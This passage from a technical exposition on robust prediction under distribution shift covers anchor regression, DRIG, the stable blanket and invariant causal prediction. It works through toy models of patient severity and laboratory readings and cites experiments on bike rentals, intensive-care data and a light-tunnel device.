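Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They predicted the square root of the count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, and used the day as the anchor. Demand varies a lot from day to day for reasons the weather doesn't explain. They split the data into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and calculated the mean squared error for each test day.

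They then compared quantiles of these daily errors. For the 90% quantile, which the error exceeds on one day in ten, the best value of γ was about 2, and the quantile was 10% lower than under ordinary least squares. For the 5% quantile, the best value was about 0.35. This agrees with the theory, since more weight on the anchor's part of the residual lowers the error on unusual days and raises it slightly on ordinary ones. The 10% figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the γ that did best on the test blocks themselves.

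### Changes in variance

An instrument can become noisier without becoming biased. Suppose that half of the training data come from an exact instrument and the other half from one whose error c is random with mean 0 and variance 2. The mean residual is zero in both halves for every a and b, so the term that γ multiplies is always zero. Anchor regression therefore returns the least-squares weight w = 1/3 however large γ is.

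Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, solve this problem with a method they call distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It compares whole risks instead of mean residuals. Let R₀(b) be the risk in a reference environment, the one with the weakest interventions, and Rₑ(b) the risk in environment e, which has weight ωₑ. DRIG minimises

R₀(b) + γ Σ ωₑ(Rₑ(b) − R₀(b)).

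In the example, this is (1 − w)² + w² + γw², which is minimized at w = 1/(2 + γ), and γ = 2 again gives 1/4. Shen and colleagues prove that the DRIG predictor is minimax over new noise vectors whose second-moment matrix is at most S₀ + γ Σ ωₑ(Sₑ − S₀), where S₀ and Sₑ are the corresponding matrices in training. As before, "at most" means that the inequality holds in every direction.

If environments differ only in their means and the reference environment has no shift, DRIG has the same objective as anchor regression. If variances differ too, DRIG protects against shifts in more directions. With two environments, DRIG can protect against shifts in all directions if the second environment has extra variation in every variable, while anchor regression can do so in at most a two-dimensional set of directions, however many covariates there are. But DRIG's basic theorem requires a reference environment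 whose second moments are the smallest in every direction. Shen and colleagues also give a weaker condition, which requires one group of environments to have sufficiently stronger interventions than the rest.

### Coefficients that vary between individuals

Both methods so far assume that the coefficients in the structural equations are fixed. Kennerberg and Wit (2023), in *Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients*, let them vary randomly between individuals, provided that their distribution is the same in every environment. Their model can therefore include hidden factors that multiply the effect of a variable, and some nonlinear systems. It also allows shifts that act on the target.

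In the small model, the reading could rise faster with severity in some patients than in others, so that X2 := gY + N2 + c, where g has mean 1 and variance s² across patients. The minimax weight then becomes 1/(2 + 2s² + C). With C = 2, raising s² from 0 to 1 lowers the weight from 1/4 to 1/6. This variation makes the reading less informative, so it lowers the weight just as a larger bound on the shift does.

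Kennerberg and Wit prove that the worst-case risk over their set of shifts equals the risk in the unshifted environment plus γ times the largest excess risk in any training environment. DRIG uses a weighted average of the excess risks instead of the largest. Their set of shifts is larger than DRIG's because it includes every shift up to γ times as strong, in second moments, as some weighted combination of the training shifts.

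### Rare large shifts

An average over environments can also describe rare but large shifts poorly. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example with two covariates. In 90% of the training data the first covariate shifts by 1 in either direction, and in the other 10% the second shifts by 3. The mean squared shift is 0.9 for each covariate, so anchor regression treats them alike. To cover the shifts of 3 it needs γ ≥ 10, which also protects against shifts of 3 in the first covariate, though that covariate never shifted by more than 1. This extra protection reduces accuracy in the common environments for no benefit.

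Londschien instead averages the squared mean residuals over only the worst fraction α of the environments, a tail average known in finance as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With α = 0.1, the new method covers the rare shifts at γ = 1. Londschien also proves that the original guarantee of anchor regression still holds when the amount of noise differs between environments. The guarantee then bounds the risk under the average noise, so a hospital with above-average noise can still have a higher risk than the bound.

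### What a wrong bound costs

All of these guarantees depend on a bound on intervention strength that the user chooses. For the small model, the table gives the worst-case risk of the predictor designed for an assumed bound when the true bound is different.

| Assumed C | True C = 0 | True C = 2 | True C = 10 | True C = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
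| 10 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.19 |
| No bound (causal) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The predictor designed for c² ≤ C has higher risk than the causal predictor once c² exceeds 2/w − 2, which equals 2 + 2C. For C = 2, the threshold is c² = 6, a shift of about 2.45, compared with the assumed limit of 1.41. For any C, the shift can exceed the assumed limit by at least 41% before the causal predictor becomes better. The risk of the predictor designed for C grows without limit as the shift increases. At c = 10 it is 6.9, compared with 25.5 for the all-features predictor.

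The table illustrates Christiansen and colleagues' result on wrongly specified interventions. No entry exceeds 1 when the assumed C is at least as large as the true C, but some entries do when it is smaller.

Their bound of 4s² on a better predictor's mean squared distance from the causal function applies only within the assumed set of shifts, so it gives no protection if that set is too small. Here s² = 1, and the minimax predictor's largest mean squared distance from X1 over the assumed shifts is 1/(2 + C). This is at most 0.5, well below the bound of 4. Outside the assumed set, the distance is w²(2 + c²), which grows without limit as c² increases.

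The assumed set can also contain the wrong kind of intervention. If the laboratory mixes up its samples, so that X2 becomes independent noise with mean 0 and variance 3, the risk is 1 + 4w². The predictor designed for C = 2 then has risk 1.25. Designing for a larger C lowers this risk, but any predictor that puts positive weight on the reading still has higher risk than the causal predictor. No bound on independent shifts covers this case, because the change in each reading depends on that patient's severity.

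### Choosing γ

In principle, γ is the square of the ratio of future shift size to training shift size. If the two instruments in the training data differ from the truth by 2 instead of 1, then γ = 2 covers shifts up to 2.83. Someone who knows the likely size of future shifts can set γ directly. Shen and colleagues say that without data from the new environment, the choice has to come from such expertise.

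The usual alternative is cross-validation that holds out whole environments. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing a quantile, such as 90%, and using the γ that minimises that quantile of the error across held-out environments. They also prove that for Gaussian data the best γ for a given quantile is the same quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is about 2.7 for 90%. They advise against using this formula in practice because real data are rarely Gaussian.

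Cross-validation can measure only the differences among the available environments. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. When they chose γ by holding out one training database at a time, they usually got a value between 1 and 4. They considered this reasonable for the six general databases used in training but too small for the three most unusual ones, which include a children's hospital in China. They also doubted that selecting γ by the worst held-out error instead of the average would help, because some hospitals are harder to predict and a large error need not come from a large shift.

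They also found that the best γ depends on the strength of ordinary regularisation, the penalty on large coefficients that prevents overfitting. When they made that penalty ten times stronger, the best γ for the linear model became about ten times smaller, and they knew of no explanation. This weakens the case for setting γ from the expected size of the shifts alone, at least when there are many covariates and some regularisation is unavoidable.

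The exact value of γ sometimes matters little. Shen and colleagues trained DRIG on single-cell gene-expression data from environments where an experiment had altered one of ten genes, then tested it on cells with alterations to other genes. The worst error hardly changed once γ exceeded about 5. However, the test used the 50 environments in which least squares fitted to unaltered cells did worst, which favours a large γ. For some alterations, the choice of γ still mattered.

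A sample from the new environment helps, even without outcomes. Shen and colleagues use one to choose γ and the weights of the training environments, so that the second moments implied by the model match those of the new covariates. In the small model, the average of X2 − X1 among new patients estimates c, and subtracting c from the readings would bring the risk down to 0.5. But a new strain that raises severity by c at every level of exposure would change that average in the same way, and subtracting c would then be a mistake. The doctor cannot distinguish the two cases without some measured outcomes.

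The choice also depends on whether the worst case is what matters. The average risk over random shifts is (1 − w)² + w²(1 + E[c²]), which is smallest at w = 1/(2 + E[c²]). With the two instruments that are off by 1, a doctor who cares about average performance should set γ to the mean squared shift, and one who cares about the worst case should set it to the largest squared shift. If the reading is off by 3 on one day in ten and exact otherwise, γ is 0.9 for the average and 9 for the worst case.

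## Can a predictor also use effects of the target safely?

Anchor regression gives the laboratory reading X2 a reduced weight because someone may shift it. But interventions do not reach every effect of the target. Suppose the doctor also has a scan, which depends on severity just as the reading does but comes from a machine that nobody adjusts. This adds one equation to the small model:

X3 := Y + N3,

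where N3 is independent of the other noises and has variance 1. Interventions can act on X1 and X2, but not on X3.

Once the doctor knows X1, the only unknown part of the severity is NY. The gaps X2 − X1 and X3 − X1 each equal NY plus independent noise of variance 1. The best predictor is X1 with no effects, (X1 + X3)/2 with only the scan, and (X1 + X2 + X3)/3 with both effects. Their training risks are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. If X2 shifts by c, the error of the all-features predictor becomes (NY − N2 − N3 − c)/3, and its risk becomes 1/3 + c²/9.

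| Environment | X1 | (X1 + X3)/2 | (X1 + X2 + X3)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| X2 shifted by 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| X2 shifted by 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| X2 shifted by 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| X2 replaced by independent noise of variance 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| X3 shifted by 2, against the assumption | 1 | 1.5 | 0.78 |

The scan halves the causal predictor's risk in every environment the doctor considers possible. It also makes the laboratory reading less useful. If the doctor knows that c² ≤ C, the best linear combination of all three covariates has a worst-case risk of (1 + C)/(3 + 2C), which is 0.43 for C = 2. Using the reading therefore lowers the worst-case risk by 0.07, compared with 0.25 without the scan at the same bound.

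The last row of the table shows the effect of a mistake about the scan, X3. The predictor (X1 + X3)/2 puts more weight on the scan than the all-features predictor does, so an unexpected shift of X3 increases its error more.

### The stable blanket

With more covariates, a graph helps separate the safe effects from the unsafe ones. Each variable has an arrow to the variables it directly affects, so here X1 → Y, Y → X2 and Y → X3. An extra node E represents the environment and has an arrow to each covariate that interventions can act on, here X1 and X2. E has no arrow to Y.

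The forbidden descendants of Y are the children of Y that have an arrow from E, and everything downstream of those children. The stable blanket is the parents of Y, the children of Y that are not forbidden, and the other parents of those children. In the example, the stable blanket is {X1, X3}. X2 is the only forbidden descendant, since a shift changes what a given reading of X2 implies about Y.

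Removing X2 alone would not be enough if other covariates depended on it. Suppose the laboratory also issues a grade X4 := X2 + N4, where N4 has variance 1, by a procedure that never changes. A doctor who drops the reading X2 but keeps the grade, predicting from X1, X3 and X4, has a training risk of 0.4. Shifting X2 by c also shifts the grade by c, which raises the risk to 0.4 + 0.04c².

The other parents of permitted children may contain no information about Y on their own, but a predictor can use them to remove their effect on those children. Suppose the scan also depends on the patient's age A, so that X3 := Y + A + N3, where A has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of severity. Using X1 and X3 without A gives a risk of 2/3 in training, and 2/3 + d²/9 if the doctor moves to a hospital where A is higher by d. If the doctor also uses A, they can subtract it from X3, and the risk is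 1/2 for every d. So A can be safe to use even when an intervention acts on it.

Niklas Pfister and co-authors introduced the stable blanket in 2021 and gave a guarantee about its average risk among invariant sets. It resembles the Markov blanket, which consists of the target's parents, its children and the children's other parents. The Markov blanket gives the best predictor for a single environment, and in the small model it is {X1, X2, X3}.

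### Lowest risk in every environment

Kühne and colleagues prove that among predictors that do not use forbidden descendants, the mean of Y given the stable blanket has the lowest risk in every environment in the set, which is stronger than a worst-case guarantee.

The proof uses two facts about the graph. First, the permitted covariates together form an invariant set, so the mean of Y given all of them is the same function in every environment. Second, given the stable blanket, the other permitted covariates add no information about Y, so that function depends only on the stable blanket. The conditional mean minimises the expected squared error, which completes the proof. It also minimises the expected value of the usual losses for predicted probabilities, so the result covers classification too.

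The parents of Y are never forbidden, because a parent of Y downstream of a child of Y would create a cycle. The stable blanket is therefore at least as good as the parents in every environment. We cannot use the theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues to choose between the two sets, because it shows that every invariant set is optimal for its own family of distributions.

The predictor with the lowest risk need not have constant risk. Kühne and colleagues ran a nonlinear simulation in which an effect of Y that was not directly intervened on was more informative about Y at some values of the other covariates than at others. An adversary could therefore raise the error by moving Y to where the effect was less informative. This accounted for about 80% of the rise in the stable blanket's error as the allowed interventions grew from 0.25 to 1. The rest came from regression error, since a model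 fitted to finite data is wrong in some regions and an intervention can move the covariates there. For the predictor based on Y's parents, regression error accounted for the whole rise. With more training data, both predictors' errors rose less, but the all-features predictor became no more stable.

### When no other predictor has a smaller worst case

A predictor that uses forbidden descendants might still have a smaller worst-case risk than the stable blanket. With shifts bounded by C = 2, combining all three covariates gives a worst-case risk of 0.43, compared with 0.5 for the stable blanket. Kühne and colleagues give two conditions, either of which rules out such an advantage.

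One condition requires a partner environment for every environment in the set. In the partner, the stable blanket has the same distribution, but the forbidden descendants add no information about Y beyond what the permitted covariates provide. For the small model, the partner can be the same environment with X2 replaced by independent noise.

In the partner environment, no predictor has lower risk than the stable-blanket predictor, even with access to all the variables. The stable-blanket predictor has the same risk in the original environment as in the partner, because the joint distribution of Y and the stable blanket is the same in both. So for every environment in the set, any other predictor f has at least as much risk in the partner as the stable-blanket predictor has in the original, and the worst-case risk of f cannot be lower than the stable-blanket predictor's. This is why, in the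 earlier example with Y := X1 + X1·NY, the causal predictor was minimax only once the set included an intervention that changed X1 and X2 together.

The other condition is easier to check, because part of it concerns only the graph. No child of Y that is free from intervention may be a descendant of a child that is intervened on. For every environment, there must also be a counterpart in which all the intervened children take values independent of everything else and the other equations stay the same. Kühne and colleagues suggest the example of a health outcome whose effects are sensor readings or patient-completed questionnaires. The condition is plausible there if tampering with one reading does not affect the others and if someone could replace all the readings open to intervention with pure noise.

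The set only has to approach such strong interventions; it need not contain them. If the shift of X2 is random with variance τ², the best possible risk with all three covariates is (1 + τ²)/(3 + 2τ²), which approaches 1/2 as τ² grows. The stable blanket is therefore minimax in the small model when shifts are unlimited, but the methods of the previous section do better when shifts are bounded and the assumed bound is correct.

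### An untouched effect behind an altered one

The graphical part of the second condition excludes a situation where the stable blanket leaves out too much predictive information. Kühne and colleagues illustrate it with a fair coin Y, a switch W and a signal V. Interventions determine how W depends on Y. V equals Y when W = 0 and randomly differs from Y with probability p when W = 1. Interventions cannot change this rule for V.

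W is a child of Y that interventions act on, and V is downstream of W, so the stable blanket excludes both. This leaves it empty, and its predictor always gives a probability of 1/2. The predictor's Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, is 0.25. Now let p = 0.1 and consider a classifier that gives the value indicated by V a probability of 1 when W = 0 and 0.9 when W = 1. Its expected score is 0 when W = 0 and 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 when W = 1, so its risk is at most 0.09 in every environment.

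The connection between Y and V does not run only through W, so no intervention on W can remove it. The same thing happens in the small model if the scan also responds to whatever determines the laboratory reading, so that X3 := Y + X2 + N3. The stable blanket shrinks to {X1}, with risk 1. But X3 − X2 equals Y + N3 in every environment, so (X1 + X3 − X2)/2 has risk 1/2 whatever happens to X2. This predictor uses X2 to correct the scan, not as direct evidence of severity.

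Kühne and colleagues prove that for regression, every graph that violates the graphical condition allows equations and environments, which they construct, where some predictor beats the stable blanket in every environment. The graph alone doesn't show that such a predictor exists, because the stable blanket has no error to reduce if Y is an exact function of its parents.

### Choosing among stable predictors

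The predictor (X1 + X3 − X2)/2 belongs to a wider class that Adarsh Subbaswamy, Peter Schulam and Suchi Saria studied in 2019. They divide the covariates into mutable ones, whose equations may change, and stable ones. Their predictor is the mean of Y given the stable covariates, under a hypothetical intervention that sets the mutable covariates to their observed values, written here as do(X2 = x). The intervention removes X2's dependence on Y, so the value x carries no information about severity, but the scan still depends on x.

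In *Causally Invariant Predictor with Shift-Robustness*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove that this predictor is the same function in every environment. They also prove that it minimises the worst-case squared error under certain conditions on the graph, or if Y and its children have additive Gaussian noise and the children's equations are linear in Y. The extended scan example meets the second set of assumptions, so no predictor there has a worst-case risk below 1/2.

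Zheng and colleagues estimate the predictor by altering the training data and then fitting an ordinary regression. In the example, they would shuffle the laboratory readings among patients to break the link with severity. They would then generate new scan values from each patient's severity and newly assigned reading. Regressing Y on all covariates in the altered data estimates the mean under do(X2 = x). Generating the scan values requires a model of how the scan depends on the reading, which the stable blanket does not need.

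Using all the stable covariates in this way doesn't always give the best worst-case performance. Kühne and colleagues give an example where Y is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. When a switch W is on, a signal V shows whether Y is at least 0, and when W is off, V is a coin flip. The predictor that sets W hypothetically and uses V predicts 0 when W is off. When W is on, it predicts −1 if V shows that Y is below 0, and 0.5 otherwise.

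| How the switch works | Risk using V and do(W) | Risk of always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training: on with probability 3/4 if Y = ±1, 1/4 if Y = 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| On only if Y = 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Always off | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The intervention in the middle row turns the signal on only where it is least useful, and the predictor then makes large errors for Y = ±1. Subbaswamy and co-authors consider the stable predictors that can be identified from the training distribution and choose the one with the lowest error on held-out data from that distribution. Here that rule selects the predictor with training risk 0.25, although always predicting 0 has a lower worst-case risk. The example shows that their selection rule gives no general worst-case guarantee. It does not refute their minimax theorems, because it violates the theorems' assumptions.

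Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, ask the same question but use a different rule. They give a graphical condition under which using the whole stable set is optimal, and otherwise search for the subset with the smallest worst-case risk. The number of subsets grows exponentially, so they group those that are equivalent for this purpose, and the search then takes polynomial time. In the example with the switch, the predictor using V has a worst-case risk of 0.75 over all ways of operating W, while always predicting 0 has a risk of 0.67. Choosing by worst-case risk would therefore correctly favor always predicting 0.

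In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on data about Alzheimer's disease. In the Alzheimer's experiment, they predicted patients' scores on the FAQ, a questionnaire about how well patients manage everyday activities, and compared methods by their largest mean squared error over the deployed environments. This measure suits a minimax method, but it covers only the environments in the data, while the search is meant to protect against every change in the mutable equations.

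If no untouched child of Y lies downstream of an altered one, hypothetically setting the mutable covariates gives the same predictor as the stable blanket. Otherwise, the stable blanket is the cautious option. It is also practical for regulated lenders or hospitals, because an auditor can see from the list of covariates which information the predictor uses.

### People who react to the predictor

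The interventions considered so far occur whether or not anyone deploys a predictor. Insurance customers who choose a car's colour to lower their premium respond to the predictor itself, so a different predictor would lead to different interventions. Kühne and colleagues describe this as a prediction-intervention game. The leader (the insurer) commits to a predictor f, and the follower (the customers) then chooses the intervention that best serves its own objective. The leader knows which covariates the follower can change but may not know the follower's objective. The leader's loss is the risk of f in the environment the follower chooses, or the largest such risk if several choices are equally good for the follower.

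If an insurer uses only the safety features, customers can lower their premium only by making a claim less likely. The stable blanket keeps this property in the small model. Suppose a hospital gives priority to patients with a high predicted severity, and patients can raise their laboratory reading, X2, by eating before the test. Raising X2 by c raises the all-features prediction by c/3 without changing severity, but it does not change the prediction (X1 + X3)/2.

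The follower in this model is a whole population, but the results also apply to people who decide individually. Customers who each look at some of their own covariates and then choose how to change other covariates behave, on average, like one follower who chooses a rule for everybody. Such a rule may make a covariate depend on others that did not influence it in training, as when customers begin to choose a colour according to their safety features. The leader can still determine the stable blanket from the training graph as long as the new inputs are neither Y nor forbidden descendants. This condition is plausible when people change an application before submitting it, but less plausible when they can change one item, watch how the system responds, and then change another.

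Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket is at least as good for the leader as the parents under two kinds of follower objective:

- **The follower wants the leader's risk to be as large as possible.** The stable blanket has no higher risk than the parents in any environment, so its largest risk is no higher either.
- **The follower wants a low average prediction, as customers who pay premiums do.** Both predictors are conditional means of Y given an invariant set, so in every environment their average prediction equals the average of Y. The follower therefore faces the same incentives under both and chooses the same environment, where the stable blanket has the lower or equal risk.

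The order can reverse for other objectives. One of the paper's examples is structured like a customer's decision about whether to install a device in the car. The device lowers the probability of a claim from 1/2 to 1/3. It also produces a signal that equals Y when the device is on and is always 0 when it is off. The signal is an effect of Y that nobody alters, so the stable blanket contains both the device's status and the signal. The customer wants the mean squared prediction to be small.

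If the insurer uses only the device's status, the prediction is 1/2 without the device and 1/3 with it. The customer installs it, since 1/9 is less than 1/4, and the insurer's risk is 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.22. If the insurer also uses the signal, the prediction with the device is exactly Y, and its mean square is 1/3. The customer then goes without the device, since 1/3 is more than 1/4, and the insurer's risk is 0.25. The stable blanket has lower or equal risk in both environments, but it leads the customer to choose the one where the insurer's risk is higher.

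Knowing the follower's objective can also justify a predictor with a poor worst case. For example, a laboratory may measure a patient's sample and a blank sample with the same instrument. The patient's reading is R := Y + δ + N and the blank reading is B := δ + N′, where δ is the instrument's drift. Y and the noise terms N and N′ each have variance 1, and there are no other covariates. Drift affects both readings, so the stable blanket is empty and the predictor based on it has risk 1. The predictor (R − B)/3 cancels the drift and has risk 2/3.

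Suppose the drift is −1 and someone can also replace R by independent noise of variance 1. The risk of (R − B)/3 then becomes 4/3, so its worst-case risk is higher than the empty set's. But a follower who wants a low average prediction wouldn't make this replacement, because it raises the average from 0 to 1/3. Against that follower, (R − B)/3 has risk 2/3 and is the better choice. Guarding against the worst case would raise this leader's risk by a third of the target's variance.

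Older research on strategic classification treats a similar situation, in which people change their covariates at some cost to obtain a favourable decision. The original versions do not model whether those changes also affect Y. Later causal versions do, but they rely on a known cost function or on deploying several predictors and observing how people respond. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt showed in 2020 that designing a classifier that gives people a reason to improve is at least as hard as finding the directions of the arrows in the causal graph. The guarantees for the stable blanket avoid this difficulty by assuming that the leader already knows the graph.

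Performative prediction is a broader framework for any case where deploying a model changes the data. Its usual procedures retrain the model on post-deployment data. The leader in the game, by contrast, has to choose before seeing any response, which suits a decision that is hard to reverse. Where retraining is easy, observing how followers respond seems more useful than guarding against every possible response.

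### Two experiments with an opponent

Kühne and colleagues first simulated games with five covariates. X1 and X2 are the parents of Y, X3 is an effect of Y that the follower does not shift, X4 is an effect that the follower can shift, and X5 depends on X4. In the linear version, the equations imply a risk of 0.16 for the parents and 0.083 for the stable blanket, whatever the follower does. Using all five covariates gives a risk of 0.016 without interference, but this rises to 0.099 if the follower shifts X4 by a constant 0.5, and to 0.35 if the shift is 1. A neural network playing the follower could do more harm than a constant shift, because it could vary the shift with each individual's severity and noise.

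They then ran a game on a physical device, the light tunnel. It is one of the Causal Chambers, laboratory devices that Juan Gamella and co-authors built for testing causal methods. A lamp with adjustable red, green and blue intensities shines through the tunnel, and sensors at three positions measure infrared and visible light. The target Y is 1 if the infrared measurement at the first position exceeds 12,500. The covariates are the three lamp settings and the four measurements at the second and third positions.

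To make the readings from the third pair of sensors an effect of Y, the experimenters first measured Y. They then set a small infrared lamp and a polarising filter near those sensors according to the value of Y, and measured again. How strongly these settings depended on Y differed among three training environments with 10,000 observations each. In training, a high infrared reading at the third position went with Y = 1. The follower could weaken or reverse this relation to lower the average prediction.

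The experimenters prepared 49 candidate environments, one without interference and 48 that combined six strengths with eight patterns for the lamp and the filter. They let the follower choose only from the 1 to 24 environments closest to a reference environment, never from all 49.

The choice of stable blanket depended on an error in the graph. Gamella and co-authors had published partial information about the tunnel's causal structure and warned that a missing arrow did not rule out an effect or a hidden confounder. If that warning is ignored, the information implies that the sensors are independent of one another given the lamp settings, so the stable blanket is the lamp settings alone. Tests on the training data rejected this independence in most environments. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden confounder such as background light. If it affects all the sensors, the readings at the second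 position contain extra information about Y, and the stable blanket also includes them.

The follower had much influence over the average prediction only when the predictor used all covariates, and that predictor had the highest error when the follower had many environments to choose from. The predictor that used only the lamp settings was stable but less accurate than the one that also used the second pair of sensors. The latter had the lowest error in the environments the follower chose, tied with stabilised classification, which tests sets of covariates for invariance without a graph and selected the same set.

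The result supports the theory on a real device whose equations were not specified. The support for the corrected graph is weaker than it looks, because the independence tests and stabilised classification used the same training data. The experimenters also chose which sensors the follower could influence, so they started with the knowledge that a real insurer or hospital would find hardest to get.

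Hidden confounders also make the stable blanket harder to define. Kühne and colleagues use a construction by Hanqing Xiang (2026) that can produce several candidate sets for one graph. In one example, the candidates are an untouched effect of Y with strength a, which gives a risk of 1/(1 + a²), and a pair of covariates linked to Y by a hidden variable, which gives a risk of 0.75. The effect has the lower risk at a = 2 (0.2) and the higher risk at a = 1/2 (0.8). The graph is the same for both values of a, so the leader needs data to choose between the sets.

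## How can invariant predictors be found when the causal graph is unknown?

A doctor or an insurer can read the stable blanket off a causal graph, but they rarely have one. Training data from several environments can partly replace the graph. If the way severity depends on the laboratory reading differs between two hospitals, we can tell without a graph that the reading alone is not an invariant set. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) based invariant causal prediction (ICP) on this observation in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*.

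### Test every set, then intersect

ICP has two steps:

1. For every set of covariates, including the empty set, test whether the distribution of the target given that set is the same in all training environments.
2. Output the covariates that belong to every set the test did not reject.

If the test rejects an invariant set with probability at most α, then ICP's output contains only causal parents of Y with probability at least 1 − α. The parents form an invariant set as long as no intervention acts on Y and no hidden confounder affects both Y and its causes. The test therefore accepts this set with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, the set is one of those that ICP intersects, so the intersection contains only parents.

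With 20 covariates, ICP runs about a million tests, but it needs no correction for multiple testing because its guarantee can fail only if the test of the true parents wrongly rejects them. ICP also doesn't require knowing which covariates the interventions acted on.

In the small model, suppose that X1 shifts by d and X2 by c. The mean of Y is then d given no covariates, X1 given X1, (2X2 + d − 2c)/3 given X2, and (X1 + X2 − c)/2 given both. The variances around these means do not change, so a set is invariant exactly when its formula is the same in every environment. With enough data for the test to make no errors, the results are these:

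| What shifts in training | Invariant sets | Output of ICP | Most predictive invariant set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | Empty | {X1, X2} |
| X2 only | Empty set, {X1} | Empty | {X1} |
| X1 only | {X1}, {X1, X2} | {X1} | {X1, X2} |
| X1 and X2, in separate environments | {X1} | {X1} | {X1} |

When only X2 shifts, the distribution of Y never changes. The data show that X2 is unsafe but give no evidence that X1 is a cause, so the output is empty, which is correct but not very useful. Bühlmann points out that the guarantee does not cover power, the chance of finding the parents, and that intersecting the sets is often conservative.

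ICP's output need not be an invariant set either. Suppose the training data come from one unshifted environment and one in which X1 shifts by 2 and X2 by 1. The two effects cancel in the formula for X2, so {X1} and {X2} are both invariant and their intersection is empty. But the empty set is not invariant, because the mean of Y differs by 2 between the environments. The output is therefore a claim about which variables are causes, and not necessarily a good set to predict from.

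Peters and colleagues also prove conditions under which the output contains every parent, given unlimited data. In linear Gaussian models, intervening on each covariate separately at least once is enough. If an intervention fixes a covariate's value, that value must differ from the covariate's usual mean. A single intervention can also be enough, for example on a parent that all the other parents influence directly and that influences none of them, unless the coefficients happen to cancel. Intervening on an effect of Y only rules out that effect as a parent.

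### Tests of invariance

For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues propose two tests. The first fits the regression on all environments except one and checks whether the errors in the remaining environment are consistent with that fit. The second, which is faster but approximate, fits a single regression on the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment.

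Without the variance check, a test that compared only the coefficients could accept {X2}. Suppose the laboratory switches to an instrument that is half as sensitive, so that X2 := Y/2 + N2. The regression coefficient of Y on X2 alone is 2/3 with either instrument, but the residual variance rises from 2/3 to 4/3 with the new one.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the idea with yeast. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in cells where some other gene has been knocked out than in ordinary cells, so the test rejects the empty set. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant. That makes YPL273W a candidate cause, but ICP outputs it only if every set that passes the test contains it.

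An analyst can sometimes create the environments from a single dataset. If a variable cannot be an effect of Y, for instance because it comes earlier in time, the analyst can split the data by its values and keep the guarantee. In the small model, an analyst who knows that exposure precedes the illness can split patients into high and low exposure groups. The invariant sets are then {X1} and {X1, X2}, just as if an intervention had shifted X1. Splitting by the laboratory reading would be a mistake, because patients with high readings are more severely ill at every level of exposure, so the test would reject even {X1}.

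Hidden confounding breaks the invariance that ICP tests for. In an earlier example, the hidden variable H influenced both X1 and Y, and the slope of Y on X1 fell from 1.5 to 1 when an intervention replaced X1 with independent noise. The test would therefore reject {X1}, although X1 is a cause of Y. Peters and colleagues also consider a weaker hypothesis, that for some coefficient b the difference Y − bX1 has the same distribution in every environment. In this example b must be 1, the causal coefficient, because no other value gives the difference the same variance in every environment. The guarantee also holds for this version, but ordinary regression no longer finds b, so the test is much harder to compute.

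### The most predictive invariant set

When the only goal is prediction, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues choose the set of predictors with the lowest prediction error among those that pass the test. Kühne and colleagues show that the stable blanket would be such a set if the training environments included every possible intervention and every independence in the data came from the graph rather than from coincidence.

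When only X2 shifts in training, this rule does better than ICP. It selects {X1}, with risk 1. ICP returns the empty set, so it can only predict the constant 0, which has risk 2 in training and 11 after X1 shifts by 3.

When only X1 shifts in training, the rule selects {X1, X2}, with risk 0.5. If the laboratory reading later shifts by 3, the risk rises to 2.75. {X1, X2} is invariant across the training environments, so the test has made no error, and more data from those environments would only confirm its result.

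Invariance over past environments does not imply invariance over future ones, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledged. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition under which it does. The condition is that whenever a set of covariates fails to screen off Y from some possible intervention, the mean of Y given that set differs between at least two of the training environments. In practice, someone who relies on the selected set has to argue that every mechanism that might change later has already changed detectably during training.

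Errors in the test are also more harmful here than in ICP. If the test fails to reject a set that is not invariant, ICP intersects one more set, which can only make its output smaller. The rule that looks for the most predictive set may select that set, because unstable effects of Y often predict well. For example, if two hospitals contribute 100 patients each and their readings differ by a shift of 0.2, a test of the mean residuals at the 5% level rejects {X1, X2} only about 17% of the time.

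Large shifts in training make this mistake less likely and the selection less necessary. Pfister and colleagues prove that in linear models, as the training interventions get stronger, the weight that ordinary least squares on the pooled data gives to every covariate outside the stable blanket approaches zero. In the small model, training shifts of ±10 reduce the weight of X2 from 1/2 to 1/102. Choosing sets by invariance is therefore most useful when the training shifts are large enough to detect but much smaller than the shifts after training.

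### Averaging over several sets

Stabilised regression, the method of Pfister and colleagues, depends less on any single test result. It fits a regression on every set of predictors and keeps those that pass a test of invariance and have a prediction error close to that of the best invariant set. Resampling the data determines how large the gap in error can be. The final prediction is the unweighted average of the predictions from the regressions that remain.

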